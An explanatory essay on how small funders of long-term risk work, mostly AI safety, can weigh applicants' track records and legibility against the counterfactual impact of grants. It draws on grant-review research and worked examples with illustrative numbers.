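# How Small Funders of Long-Term Risk Work Can Weigh Project Quality Against the Difference Their Money Makes

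## Who the small funders are and what they have to decide

Long-term risk work is research, policy work and institution-building that aims to lower the chance of a catastrophe large enough to kill much of humanity or permanently damage its prospects. It mostly addresses advanced artificial intelligence (AI), engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Donors fund much of this work, and they favor AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), one of the field's established funders, put 86% of its 2025 money into AI and 7% into biosecurity, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025).

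Small funders are individual donors, small funds and regrantors (people entrusted with giving away someone else's money) who work alongside foundations that give away hundreds of millions of dollars a year. They typically make grants of a few thousand to a few hundred thousand dollars, and many do it part-time. They read applications from people they have never met, for work whose results may take years to appear. They can see how productive a project has been, how well organised its people are and how clearly they write, but they want to know how much better their money would make the world.

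### Why small funders exist beside large ones

The most obvious reason is that each grant takes staff time. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*'s (2026) best guess is that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the largest funder in AI safety, made 226 public grants worth about $400 million in 2025, or nearly $1.8 million each on average. The *Bulletin* also puts its 2026 giving at about $1 billion, with a staff of 70. If those 70 people gave all of it in $50,000 grants, each would have to make more than 280 grants a year, or more than one every working day.

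So large funders set minimum grant sizes. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), for years a main source of small grants in the field, wrote in late 2024 that most major funders had minimums in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. According to Manifund (2025), a regranting platform, the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy rarely considered grants under $200,000.

A lot of work falls below those floors. EA Funds, the organisation that housed the LTFF, argues that most new organisations start on small cheques and that whether a pilot runs often depends on a first $25,000. The LTFF also funded people changing careers, researchers working outside the AI companies, and projects unusual enough to embarrass a larger institution. In most cohorts of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, more than two-thirds of the participants applied to the LTFF for money. Legal status also limits where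 people can get money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund cannot recommend a grant to an individual without a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives the grant on that person's behalf. Yet Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting* argues that many of the best small grants go to people and groups without charity status.

A very small grant can sometimes make a large difference. In October 2023 the regrantor Joel Becker paid $7,200 for five weeks of Rob Long's time, so that Long could research AI consciousness instead of applying for jobs. A year later Long founded Eleos AI, which has since raised more than $2 million, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026). Manifund chose this case from several hundred grants for a fundraising appeal, so it doesn't show what a typical grant achieves. EA Funds expects most early-stage grants to achieve little or nothing, and an occasional large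 success to make up for the rest.

People disagree about whether individuals should choose these grants themselves. EA Funds thinks most donors would achieve more by giving through a fund, because a person without a wide network hears mainly about organisations with communications staff, and so funds the projects that are easiest to find, which tend to need the money least. Manifund replies, in effect, that professionals have limited attention too. It argues that many people know of a few good opportunities that no full-time grantmaker has noticed, and that their first $100,000 of grants may do more good than a professional's last $100,000. Both organisations were raising money when they made these arguments, and neither compared results. The two claims are compatible, since individuals have much more reason to choose their own grants if they have special knowledge of part of the field.

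### The funders in late 2026

The set of small funders changed considerably during 2026. In August, the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) announced in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that they were stepping back and closing the fund. Since 2017 the LTFF had made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, a little over $40,000 each on average. Its lead's reasons included that other funders now run high-volume programmes, that the managers saw better uses for their time, and that some grants raised legal difficulties. Some of the grants the lead was most excited about, such as those to individuals, to companies or for work close to politics, took disproportionate time and created disproportionate risk for the charity that housed the fund. A small grant to an unusual recipient can take nearly as much work to process as a large one to an ordinary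 charity, which helps explain why so few institutions make such grants.

The outgoing managers are directing about three-quarters of the remaining balance, some $2.8 million, to existing applicants and similar projects. The other quarter goes to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which EA Funds launched with a new full-time team and about $1 million. EA Funds expects a large amount of AI wealth to flow into philanthropy and wants the new fund to help start organisations that could use it. Grants will typically stay below $150,000. Anyone can apply at any time, but biosecurity and nuclear projects qualify only where they overlap with AI.

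Longview Philanthropy is also closing its public fund. Its *Emerging Challenges Fund* (2026) explained that a public fund covering several causes needs sustained attention, while Longview's strength is advising major donors. Since August 2022 the fund had passed on more than $3.5 million from over 2,000 donors, and Longview planned one last round for late 2026.

These two closures removed the options that an independent evaluator had checked. Giving What We Can, which evaluates funds on behalf of ordinary donors, had relied on those two funds for its catastrophic-risk recommendations since 2023. It reported in *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) that it then approached eight possible replacements and found one ready for evaluation, a Longview fund for nuclear weapons policy. It intends to evaluate more in early 2027, including the Transformative AI Fund. Until then, donors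 who would rather delegate have little vetted advice about whom to choose.

SFF is still operating, and expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million in 2026 on behalf of the investor Jaan Tallinn. A panel of recommenders and a formula determine the grants, which it planned to announce through the autumn. Its average grant in 2025 was roughly $390,000 on the *Bulletin*'s figures, so it is hardly a small funder itself. But it helps small funders by publishing lists of organisations that its recommenders think could use more than Tallinn gave. The 2025 list, in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), covers funding opportunities beyond the $34.92 million in grants that SFF expected to make.

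Manifund's regrantors work at the other end of the scale. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* reports 331 grants totalling $5.1 million, an average of about $15,000. Thirteen regrantors gave away $2 million in the 2025 programme. For 2026, Manifund sought at least $2 million and hoped for $5 million. It now also lets donors join as regrantors of their own money. Manifund's *Who we'd like as regrantors* (2026) proposed starting budgets of $50,000 and invited professional grantmakers to take one, since even they come across grants too small or too strange for their employers.

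Lightcone Commons, the newest option, falls somewhere in between. Oliver Habryka, one of the LTFF's managers, opened it in July 2026 as a shared platform where funders see the same applications and split the cost of projects that more than one of them wants. He expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million, part of it from the LTFF's remaining balance. Lightcone Commons had decided those grants by mid-November. Individuals can apply. Zvi (2026), one of the evaluators, wrote in the blog post *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that anyone giving away $100,000 or more in the year could take part as a funder. In the launch post, *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka advised funders who want to pick projects themselves rather than defer to an evaluator to set aside about 50 hours a round.

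### Quality, legibility and the difference money makes

Fifty hours is little time to review hundreds of applications, so it helps to be clear about what those hours are for. Most of this can be explained with five terms.

*Project quality* is how much good a project would do if it went ahead. If neighbours plan to repair a playground, the project's quality is how much children would gain from the repair, whoever pays for it. A funder cannot observe this in advance and has to infer it from the available evidence.

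One of those signs is the *track record*, which is what the applicant has already produced, including how much and how fast. *Legibility* is how easily an outsider can see what a project does and why it might work. A restaurant with its menu and prices in the window is more legible than one with a closed door and no sign, though the food may be just as good in both. Longview set up its Emerging Challenges Fund explicitly for work that was both effective and legible. That was a reasonable promise to make to 2,000 donors who would never meet the grantees, but it meant that hard-to-explain projects had to find funding elsewhere.

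*Counterfactual impact* is the difference between what happens with the grant and what would have happened without it. Suppose someone pays for a friend's train ticket to a wedding. If the friend would have stayed at home, the money put a guest in the room. If she had already decided to go, it only made her a little richer. In symbols,

counterfactual impact = (value of what happens with the grant) − (value of what would have happened without it).

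The *funding bar* is the value per dollar of the best use the funder would otherwise make of the money, so a funder should pass over any project that does less good per dollar than that. Large foundations sometimes state their bar as a number. *Giving Tuesday* (Zvi, 2026) reprints a fundraising letter from Balsa Research, a small policy group Zvi works with. The letter quotes Dylan Matthews of Coefficient Giving on the bar for its global health and wellbeing teams, which is that each dollar has to produce 1,000 units of benefit on the foundation's own scale. Small funders rarely have such a figure. The examples that follow set the bar at one unit per dollar, so a unit is the good a dollar would do in its next-best use.

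The same letter also describes grants that changed little. Balsa works on American shipping law rather than catastrophic risk, but funders in any field could make the same mistake. It gave a total of about $60,000 to two teams of academic researchers, and neither has yet produced meaningful results. Balsa's Jennifer Chen concluded that economists in training at prestigious universities have so many options that one more source of funding makes little difference to them. A funder scoring applications would have rated both teams highly for their strong institutions and good prospects of publication, but those strengths also meant they could do without Balsa's money.

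A funder could score most applications on visible qualities in an afternoon by counting papers, checking that the budget adds up, and seeing whether the plan has dates. It is harder to tell from an application what would happen without the grant. That depends on what other funders would do, whether the applicant would work unpaid or take a job, and whether somebody else would do the same thing a few months later. The applicant may not know the answers, and has a reason to slant them. Lightcone Commons warns its funders that there are very few reliable proxies for a good grant, and even fewer that applicants cannot game.

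Funders who are short of time are even more tempted to judge projects by their visible qualities. The blog Astral Codex Ten runs a small grants programme, which received 654 applications in 2025 and funded 42. In *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), the organiser admitted rejecting some good ideas only because the evaluators could not examine them deeply enough to feel comfortable. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi (2025) wrote that he spent well over the required hours as a recommender for SFF and still found heavy reliance on rules of thumb inevitable. He told readers who knew of something better than his picks to fund it, especially if it was obscure or hard for outsiders to assess. That is decent advice for readers with private knowledge, but it doesn't explain how a stranger could tell a good obscure project from a bad one.

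### Two applications for $50,000

Two invented applications will make the problem concrete. Every number attached to them is an illustration and comes from no real grant.

Application A comes from an established team that has finished projects before. The proposal is polished and easy to follow, with a dated plan and an itemised budget. Application B comes from an outsider whom nobody in the funder's circle knows. It may contain a good idea, but the argument starts in the middle and the reader has to work out what the money would buy.

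Each asks for $50,000, and the funder can pay for either, both or neither. For simplicity, a project that turns out good is worth 4 units per dollar and any other project is worth nothing. (Real projects can half succeed, and some do harm.) A good $50,000 project therefore produces 200,000 units, while the same money would produce 50,000 at the funding bar. The funder does not know how likely A or B is to turn out good, or what would happen to each if the funder turned it down.

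## Judging a project by its record and its organisation

A funder can most easily judge whether A or B will turn out well from what the applicants have already produced and how well they run their affairs. A has plenty to show on both counts, while B has nothing as far as the funder can tell.

### Past output

A track record is evidence of abilities that an application can't demonstrate, such as finishing what one starts or noticing early that a plan has failed. Sarah Constantin, who has evaluated applications for both ACX Grants and SFF, writes in *Some Ways I Think About Evaluating Grant Applications* that she gives credit for concrete accomplishments, ideally listed in a few bullet points with links to the work. She also favours work that takes rare skill and is hard to fake, such as laboratory experiments or building something physical, partly because a capable person who has put a lot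 of effort into a project has in effect bet on it, which a stranger can take seriously. She adds that software and mathematics are weaker evidence than they used to be because AI tools have made them easier to produce.

Constantin also gives credit for initiative. Other evaluators sometimes objected that academics had already published on an applicant's method. She replied that those academics might have left the field or not want to take the idea further, whereas the applicant was asking for money to work on it full-time.

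Checking a record takes an hour or two. The funder can open the links, read one piece of work properly (or ask someone in the field to), and ask a former collaborator which parts the applicant did. The funder can also compare what the applicant promised in an earlier proposal with what they produced and when. In *What I didn’t expect about being a funder*, James Özden says he cuts the stated goals of 95% of the groups he hears from by at least half before considering how valuable it would be to achieve them. An applicant's own record of keeping promises is a better basis for this adjustment than a flat 50%.

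Even a well-checked record only partly predicts later success. The blog Nintil, in a review of research on grant-making in science, describes a model that used scientists' most-cited papers to predict who would later become an investigator of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a prestigious American appointment. In a sample of 466 people, the best version of the model explained 16% of the variation. Records of who produced what are unusually good in science, so funders in other fields should probably expect their predictions to be less accurate.

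New applicants are hard to judge by their record, because having no record looks the same on a form as having a bad one. Constantin likes to be the first to fund outsiders who lack networks or polish, but finds it much easier to trust them if they can show results. Those results can be small. A prototype built in the evenings without funding may be better evidence than a long report from a team that had two years and a budget, so the funder should ask what the applicant had to work with.

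Slow or risky research also produces thin records. Schweiger, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds*, describe a study of the European Research Council that found a bias against applicants with a history of high-risk work. Most of the bias arose at the first stage, when panel members had only a short description and a CV. A small funder skimming applications is in much the same position. For long projects, Özden advises looking for intermediate milestones, since even a plan that takes decades rests on assumptions that can be tested sooner. If a researcher has published no papers in four years, a funder could look at drafts and abandoned approaches instead.

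Other records look better than they are because the output is easy to count. Özden quotes Kevin Starr of the Mulago Foundation, who refuses to treat trainings, workshops or "people reached" as impact. Risk projects often report such counts. If a course has taught 300 people about AI safety, the funder still needs to know what some of them went on to do.

### Refusing the person or the idea

Funders often turn down a project because of who would run it. Linch (2022), in *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker*, described rejections at the LTFF, which Linch had joined that January as a part-time guest manager. Linch would not have been surprised if the fund rejected more than half of its applications at first sight because they had no plausible story for how they would improve the long-term future. When the managers rejected a project they had seriously considered, it was mostly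 because they doubted that the applicant was a good fit for it. The applicant might lack general competence or the skills for that project, or the managers might have vetted the applicant badly.

Linch gave no counts, and most of Linch's own grants were in forecasting, so this is one insider's impression. It is plausible because early plans change a lot, and a funder who backs a good person with a flawed plan can hope that the person will fix it.

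A refusal on these grounds is weak evidence against the idea. Linch had often heard that the LTFF did not fund some cause or region, when usually nobody suitable had applied yet. Nor is a refusal a judgement of the person's overall ability. Someone who submits a poorly scoped research project might make an excellent operations manager, but a grant application is a poor way to find that out.

If so much depends on the person, a funder who already knows the applicant has an advantage. Constantin is comfortable giving extra credit to people she knows and thinks well of. She distinguishes this from wanting to fund friends, and argues that knowing someone to be trustworthy is much stronger evidence than what a funder can quickly learn about a stranger. Such personal knowledge is a large part of what small funders have to offer, though it doesn't help B.

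It also creates conflicts of interest. Linch at first withdrew from decisions with even small conflicts, then concluded that the people with the most conflicts often knew the most, and that decisions got worse without them. Linch's later practice was to withdraw for a romantic relationship, very probably for a shared employer or home, and probably for a close friendship. In other cases, Linch disclosed the connection and stayed involved. A donor acting alone has no committee to hand the decision to, but can still ask someone with no connection to the applicant to read the application.

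When a funder doesn't know an applicant, Constantin recommends a quick check that the applicant is a real person with a roughly suitable background. Her rule of thumb for research grants is that almost all qualified applicants either have a doctorate and a research post or are doctoral students. She admits that such rules are crude. In long-term risk work, this one would exclude many of the career changers and independent researchers whom small funders support. It would be safer to treat a lack of these credentials as a reason to look for other evidence than as a reason to reject.

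### Safeguards and tidiness

When funders call a project well organised, they may mean that it has safeguards or that it is tidy. Safeguards protect the money and keep reports about it accurate. They include a legal entity that the funder can identify, clear control over spending, and honest accounts. Tidiness includes a good website, prompt filings and a neat project plan. A missing safeguard can be enough to stop a grant, but untidiness seldom should be. Neither is much of a guide to how useful the work is, because a programme with an excellent board can still be useless, and a valuable project can be disorganised in its first year.

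A funder can check the safeguards with a few questions:

- Who exactly receives the money, and who can spend it?
- What happens to the remainder if the project closes?
- Does the founder personally own the website, mailing list or software that the grant would pay for?
- Does the organisation pay the founder's relatives or companies, and who approved that?
- How much did it raise and spend last year?

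A founder should be able to answer most of these on the spot. It is a bad sign if the answers leave the funder more confused, or if the "team" is only a group of supportive friends. The standard should rise with the size of the grant. Someone asking for $5,000 to write a report doesn't need a board, and can reasonably take the money into a personal account as long as the funder knows. An organisation asking for $500,000 should have someone independent of the founder overseeing the spending.

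A group's honest account of its work includes bad news. Özden, whose grants include work on animal welfare, usually hears about a group's problems from somebody else, and he trusts a group much more when it tells him itself. His example is the Maternal Health Initiative, whose founders spent nearly two years on a programme, concluded that it brought little benefit, and closed the charity. The reaction he heard was overwhelmingly positive. If those founders applied for another grant, a sensible funder would probably count the closure in their favour, even though their record would include a failed organisation.

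Özden is nevertheless reluctant to fund a young organisation unless it fills an important gap at the right time, has strong people with the right skills and networks, and has either a good track record or a compelling plan. He worries that charities get little correction, because they can carry on for as long as their story persuades donors, whereas a company that serves nobody eventually runs out of money. A first grant to a weak group may therefore start something that uses up money and talent for years.

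A commenter on his post replied that without early funders there would be no new organisations, and that individuals may be better placed than funds to take that risk. They also thought that new groups often get too much money too soon, and could benefit from a year or two on very little money while they work out what to do. This suits small funders and partly addresses Özden's worry, since a group with no staff is easier to close.

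### How well expert scores predict results in science

Science funding is the best place to see how well careful review of applications predicts results, because researchers can compare reviewers' scores with later papers and citations. Much of the evidence comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where expert panels score applications and each score is converted to a percentile. Lower percentiles are better.

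Review panels appear to predict which projects will do well. In an analysis of more than 130,000 NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 2008, a panel score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer high-impact publications and 14% fewer follow-on patents, according to *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (2025). The analysis controlled for the applicants' earlier publications, grants and institutions, so the scores added information beyond what was in a CV.

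Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the same data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores at the 20th percentile or better, because the NIH now seldom funds grants with worse scores. Within this group, the score explained about 1% of the variation in productivity. Grants at the 2nd percentile or better drew more citations, but from the 3rd to the 20th the score made almost no difference. If one picks a grant at random from the more-cited half and another from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant has the better score about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score, 17% drew no citations.

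These two results are compatible because a 15% shift in the average is hard to see when citation counts vary so widely. The median grant in the full data drew 116 citations, while the average was 291 because a few grants drew thousands. Even the success of the top 2% may partly reflect fame, since scientists tend to cite people who are already well known.

Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, describes a natural test of whether the position of the funding line matters. When the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act gave the NIH extra money, its heart, lung and blood institute funded 165 projects that it would otherwise have rejected, alongside 458 that had met the line. The two groups had statistically indistinguishable citation impact per dollar. This doesn't prove that they were equal, but any difference was too small to detect among 623 grants.

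Schweiger and colleagues found that studies of grant review report either no relationship or a weak one between an application's ranking and its later success, as measured by publications. They cite a review suggesting that panels may be able to separate good proposals from flawed ones but have more trouble distinguishing among the best.

Funders do not always follow past performance, even when they have the record available. *Past performance, peer review, and project selection* (Van den Besselaar and Leydesdorff, 2009) examined 1,186 applications to the Dutch research council for the social and behavioural sciences, which funded 275 of them. On average, the successful applicants had published more in the preceding three years (4.5 papers against 2.7) and had better referee scores. But a similar number of the most-cited rejected applicants had published more than the successful ones (6.9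 papers against 4.4). The rejected applicants whom referees rated highest also had scores as good as those of the successful applicants.

The comparison is a little unfair to the council because it sets the top 30% of unsuccessful applicants against all the successful ones, including the weak. Still, it suggests that the council rejected applicants with thin records and then chose among the rest on other grounds. The researchers did not track what anyone produced afterwards, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the council chose badly.

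### Why scores fail among the strong

Some simple arithmetic explains why a score can sort a whole pile well and still fail near the top. Suppose that a reader's score is the project's true quality plus an error. The share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences is then

share = (variance of quality) / (variance of quality + variance of error).

Suppose a reader's errors have a standard deviation of 1 point, and quality across the whole pile has a standard deviation of 2 points. Quality then accounts for 4 / (4 + 1), or 80%, of the variance in scores, and the reader sorts the pile well. If the weak applications are removed, quality among the rest might have a standard deviation of only half a point. The reader's errors are as large as before, but the differences in quality are much smaller, so the share falls to 0.25 / (0.25 + 1), or 20%.

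Researchers can estimate this share by having several people score the same applications. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, list earlier estimates for a single reviewer that run from 0.17 to 0.37. Averaging over several readers helps, because their errors partly cancel. If one reader's share is r, the average of k readers has a share of

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

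The reliability of a single reader's score was 0.26 at the Austrian Science Fund. At that level, the combined scores of three readers have a reliability of about 0.51. It takes nine readers to pass 0.75, the usual threshold for good reliability, and small funders rarely have that many.

Hesselberg and colleagues also analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found average reliability between 0.50 and 0.65. Only 3.1% of the disagreement came from reviewers who consistently differed from their colleagues. Most of it was specific to particular applications or had no identifiable source, so finding more consistent reviewers would not help much. The researchers expect clearer criteria to bring modest gains. Even if nine reviewers agree, they may all be making the same mistake.

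The NIH figures also look worse than they should because every application is scored but outcomes exist only for funded projects, a problem that Wang traces to Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*. The funding cutoff excludes most low-scoring applications, where scores might have been most useful. The few that do get funded are not typical, since somebody usually had a reason to make an exception for them.

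The same thing can mislead a small funder who looks back over past grants. If a fund supports anyone with either a strong record or a brilliant idea, nearly all its grantees with thin records will have brilliant ideas, while many with strong records will have ordinary ones. Comparing the two groups, the fund could easily conclude that records don't matter, or even that they count against people, when they might have been a good guide among all its applicants.

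Wang avoided this problem by following 10,625 papers that the International Conference on Learning Representations, a large machine-learning conference, rejected between 2017 and 2024. Wang used later citations to judge which of them the conference should have accepted if it had room for a few more. Choosing the papers with the highest average scores beat drawing lots, so the scores were still informative among rejected papers. Choosing papers that one reviewer liked much more than the others did was no better than a lottery, to within 5 percentile points. When the extra places came to 10% of the number accepted, choosing by average score beat choosing by one reviewer's enthusiasm by 7.75 percentile points.

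These were finished papers, which are easier to judge than plans, and Wang could verify later citations for only about 70% of the eligible rejected papers. Still, a donor who reads alone is a single reviewer, so the result is a reason to get a second opinion before trusting strong enthusiasm. The result applies less when the enthusiasm comes from private knowledge of the applicant, which conference reviewers mostly lack.

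### From science to risk work

The NIH figures probably understate how well a small funder can make a first cut. NIH panels were comparing proposals that had already beaten most of their competitors. A small fund's applications range from excellent projects to ones with no plausible case, so even a rough look at the record and the plan will rule out many weak ones.

There is less reason for optimism after the first cut. A small funder has fewer readers than a research council, and the field agrees less about what good work looks like. Citations are also a poor measure of success here. A memo that changes a regulator's mind may never be cited, so a score that fails to predict citations might predict what the funder cares about better or worse than it predicts citations. None of these studies measured anything like a reduction in catastrophic risk.

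Record and organisation are therefore good reasons to drop an application, but they don't help much in ranking decent ones. Linch reached a similar view from practice, finding that more time on a grant rarely changes the decision. Most borderline applications are borderline because they would do a modest amount of good either way. Extra time is worthwhile only when a project might be either very good or very harmful and investigation could show which.

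Some invented numbers show what this means for A and B. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that 100 applications survive the first cut. Forty come with a solid record, and 20 of those turn out good. Sixty come without one, and 12 of those turn out good. A then has a 50% chance of being good and B has 20%. At 4 units per dollar for a good project, their expected values if they go ahead are:

| Application | Chance of being good | Expected units per dollar | Expected units from $50,000 |
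|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 2.0 | 100,000 |
| B | 20% | 0.8 | 40,000 |

On quality alone, A comfortably clears the funding bar of 50,000 units and B falls short. But a funder who applied that rule to every proposal would reject 12 of the 32 good projects. The 20% is an average over everyone without a record, so B might be far better or far worse, and the funder can't yet tell which from a proposal that starts in the middle.

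## Telling a badly presented project from a bad one

A funder can reasonably count B's confusing proposal against it, because people who have thought a project through can usually explain it. But some good projects have terrible proposals, so how much the funder should mark B down depends on how common such projects are.

### How much a poor proposal should count

Take 100 applications, of which 20 would turn out good. Suppose that 30% of the good ones and 60% of the bad ones come with a poor proposal. (These numbers, and all the sums that follow from them, are illustrations.)

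| Proposal | Good projects | Bad projects | Chance of being good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 6 | 48 | 11% |
| Polished | 14 | 32 | 30% |

The table looks at presentation alone, so A starts at 20% like everybody else, without the credit it earned for its record.

A poor proposal roughly halves the chance that a project is good. A good project is worth 4 units per dollar, so an application needs a 25% chance of being good to reach the funding bar. A funder who went by presentation alone would therefore fund every polished application and no others, backing 32 bad projects and missing 6 of the 20 good ones.

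How far any sign should move the funder depends on a ratio:

odds of being good afterwards = odds before × (share of good projects with the sign) / (share of bad projects with the sign).

Before the funder sees a poor proposal, the odds that the project is good are 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. Good projects produce poor proposals 30% of the time and bad ones 60%, so multiplying the odds by 30/60 gives 1 to 8, which is the 11% in the table. If good and bad projects showed a sign equally often, the ratio would be 1 and the funder should ignore that sign. The cause of a poor proposal therefore matters, because awkward English is probably about as common among good projects as among bad ones, while having no plan is much rarer among good ones.

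### Why proposals come out badly

| Cause | How much it says about the work | Sign | Cheap test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing in a second language | Little | Clumsy sentences that contain specific facts | A work sample, such as code, data or a design |
| No experience of funders | Little | Plenty on the work, almost nothing on impact or budget | A short call with direct questions |
| A new field | Little | Unfamiliar terms and no obvious comparison | A work sample, read by someone in the nearest established field |
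| Confidentiality | Little | Gaps only in the sensitive places, with a reason | A reference from someone who has seen the details |
| No plan | Much | A topic and some hopes, but no first step | A request for one concrete next step, with a date |
| Confused aims | Much | Activities that would not lead to the stated goal | A call asking which result would make the applicant stop |
| No effort | Much | Unanswered questions, and text that would suit any funder | A request for one missing item |

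When an application is written in clumsy English, a funder can check whether it contains concrete details. A funder learns more from "We will test 40 sample from three sewage plant" than from a fluent paragraph about the urgency of preventing pandemics. A call may be the wrong test, because someone who struggles to write English may struggle even more to speak it to a stranger.

Inexperience with funders is easy to mistake for weak thinking. In *Grant applications and grand narratives*, Elizabeth, a researcher who has applied to several funders in this field, describes getting a grant with a very brief justification. She wrote only that her project would improve how people in effective altruism (a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with money and careers) form their beliefs. She felt able to stop there only because she knew the judges and because the funder had said it would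 ask follow-up questions. She suspects that people with equally good projects but less inside knowledge miss out on funding. Others may never apply. When Coefficient Giving called for biosecurity proposals, it said people with exciting ideas were often too slow to ask for money, and it invited quick expressions of interest even from those unsure whether their project was ready.

Confidentiality needs more care because applicants can also use it as an excuse. A researcher who has found a weakness in the screening of DNA orders should not describe it on an application form. But the budget, the dates and the names of the team are rarely dangerous to disclose, so a proposal that is vague about those too has some other problem. If no independent reviewer may see the details, the funder can't distinguish the project from one with no substance and can reasonably decline it.

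A missing plan is a bad sign when an applicant wants $50,000 to carry out a project, but much less so when the applicant is asking for time to make a plan. Coefficient Giving offers founders of AI safety organisations $200,000 to $2 million at the earliest stage, usually as research or planning grants, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Small funders can make the same distinction between planning a project and carrying it out when they give much smaller sums.

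Whatever the test, the funder should decide beforehand what would count as passing, because otherwise a pleasant half-hour call will make almost anyone seem promising. References can also mislead. A commenter on Kim's *What's wrong with grantmaking?* (2026) pointed out that referees have little incentive to be honest, and that a software engineer's former colleagues may not know whether the engineer could found an organisation. It helps to ask referees for facts, such as what the applicant finished and who else worked on it, rather than for an opinion.

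The funder could reasonably ask B for 200 words on what would happen in the first month and what the funder could look at by the end of it. Someone with a real project can write that in an hour, even if badly.

### What a test is worth

Suppose 80% of good projects and 10% of bad ones pass the test. Of the 54 applications with poor proposals, about 5 of the 6 good ones and about 5 of the 48 bad ones pass. If both applications pass, B, which has a poor proposal, has a 50% chance of being good, and A, which is polished, has a 78% chance.

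The test's value is how much it improves the funder's decision. Without the test, the funder would reject B and spend the $50,000 on its next-best option, which produces 50,000 units. With the test, there is an 18% chance that B passes and the funder instead supports a project worth 100,000 units on average, a gain of 50,000. That chance is worth about 8,900 units, or $8,900 at the funding bar.

The sum for A needs one more step, because on presentation alone the funder would have paid for A anyway.

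| | A (polished) | B (poor) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being good before the test | 30% | 11% |
| Chance of passing | 31% | 18% |
| Chance of being good after passing | 78% | 50% |
| Expected gain over the bar without a test | 10,870 | 0 |
| Expected gain over the bar with a test | 33,040 | 8,890 |
| Value of the test | 22,170 | 8,890 |

Testing A is worth about $22,200, because the test can stop the funder from paying for a polished project that is bad. The funder should therefore test A first. B is also worth testing if the test costs less than $8,900, and ten hours of work at $100 an hour would cost $1,000.

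The case for testing B depends on the test being strict, though. If 30% of bad projects passed instead of 10%, B would have only a 25% chance of being good after passing. That is exactly the funding bar, so the test would be worth nothing. The same lenient test would still be worth about $15,200 for A, so a funder who only has time for a friendly chat would do better to have it with A.

The size of the budget also matters. Testing all 46 polished applications would find about 14 that pass, and funding those would cost about $720,000. A funder with $200,000 could spend all of it on them at about 3.1 units per dollar, while B would offer only 2.0 even after passing. That funder's bar is therefore higher than one unit, and B doesn't meet it. This comparison leaves out who else would pay for A or B, which could easily reverse the order.

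### How applicants learn to look legible

Applicants notice what funders reward. Zvi was a recommender in a 2021 SFF round that allocated $9.6 million. Afterwards he listed what would get an applicant more money, and stressed that this was not what he wished applicants would do. The list included fitting a familiar cause and having a familiar story of impact, knowing insiders without creating a conflict of interest, and asking for a lot.

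Asking for a lot worked partly because SFF's software was set by default to treat each extra dollar as doing less good than the one before, down to the last dollar the applicant could use. An organisation that needed $200,000 was therefore more likely to get it if it could describe some use for $400,000. Zvi also thought the round had more money than obvious places to put it. Recommenders were short of time and mostly checked that nothing was wrong with a project, so being acceptable mattered far more than being the best. People who had tried something ambitious and failed were at a disadvantage because they had nothing concrete to show.

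This is one recommender's view of one round, in a year when money was plentiful. ACX Grants, which turns down most of its applicants, also has to choose among acceptable projects. But as Zvi pointed out, small donors still need to find the best project, whereas a fund with too much money only needs to find enough good ones.

*Grant applications and grand narratives* describes the same pressure from the applicant's side. The LTFF and another funder, Lightspeed, asked what impact a project would have on the world, and SFF asked for a plan to improve humanity's long-term prospects. Elizabeth wanted to offer nutrition tests to vegans in effective altruism to see whether they had a problem. Her project felt small next to those questions, and she felt an urge to claim more than she believed. When she applied for money to review the research on stimulants, she found herself adding a protocol for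 personal drug trials that she didn't want to develop, but she removed it before submitting.

She argues that such questions favour people who don't mind lying and penalise the underconfident. They can also put off people who care about the work for its own sake. A friend of hers liked organising a community and felt bad about having to justify it as a way to prevent catastrophe.

A commenter replied that applicants will always exaggerate because funders want a lot of impact per dollar, and that careful reviewers can allow for it. The commenter also thought that a project with an easy story about changing the world, such as monitoring wastewater for new pandemics, really is more likely to change it. Elizabeth partly agreed. When applicants understand the problem well, she prefers a large ambition to a modest one. But she would take good understanding and a modest goal over a grand vision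 with mediocre thinking, and she believes that forms that reward vision too heavily produce more mediocre thinking.

The disagreement depends on how well reviewers see through large claims, and nobody in the exchange had data on that. The application form is easy to change, though. Elizabeth suggests asking separately why the applicant wants to do the project and how it would reduce risk, and letting applicants compare their project with earlier grants. She would also ask for several possible outcomes, from a disappointing one to a one-in-a-thousand success, so that applicants can describe what they dream of achieving without promising to achieve it.

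### What AI-written proposals do to the evidence

Presentation is informative only while a clear proposal takes effort and understanding to write. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can produce one in seconds. Suppose that, as a result, only 10% of good applications and 15% of bad ones look poor. If 20 of 100 applications are good, 18 good ones and 68 bad ones will look polished. A polished application then has a 21% chance of being good, barely above the base rate of 20%.

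That is below the 25% needed to reach the bar, so the funder can no longer support polished applications without testing them, and there are now 86 polished applications instead of 46. A poor proposal is also weaker evidence of a bad project, because it leaves a 14% chance that the project is good. The test is now worth about $12,900 for B, up from $8,900.

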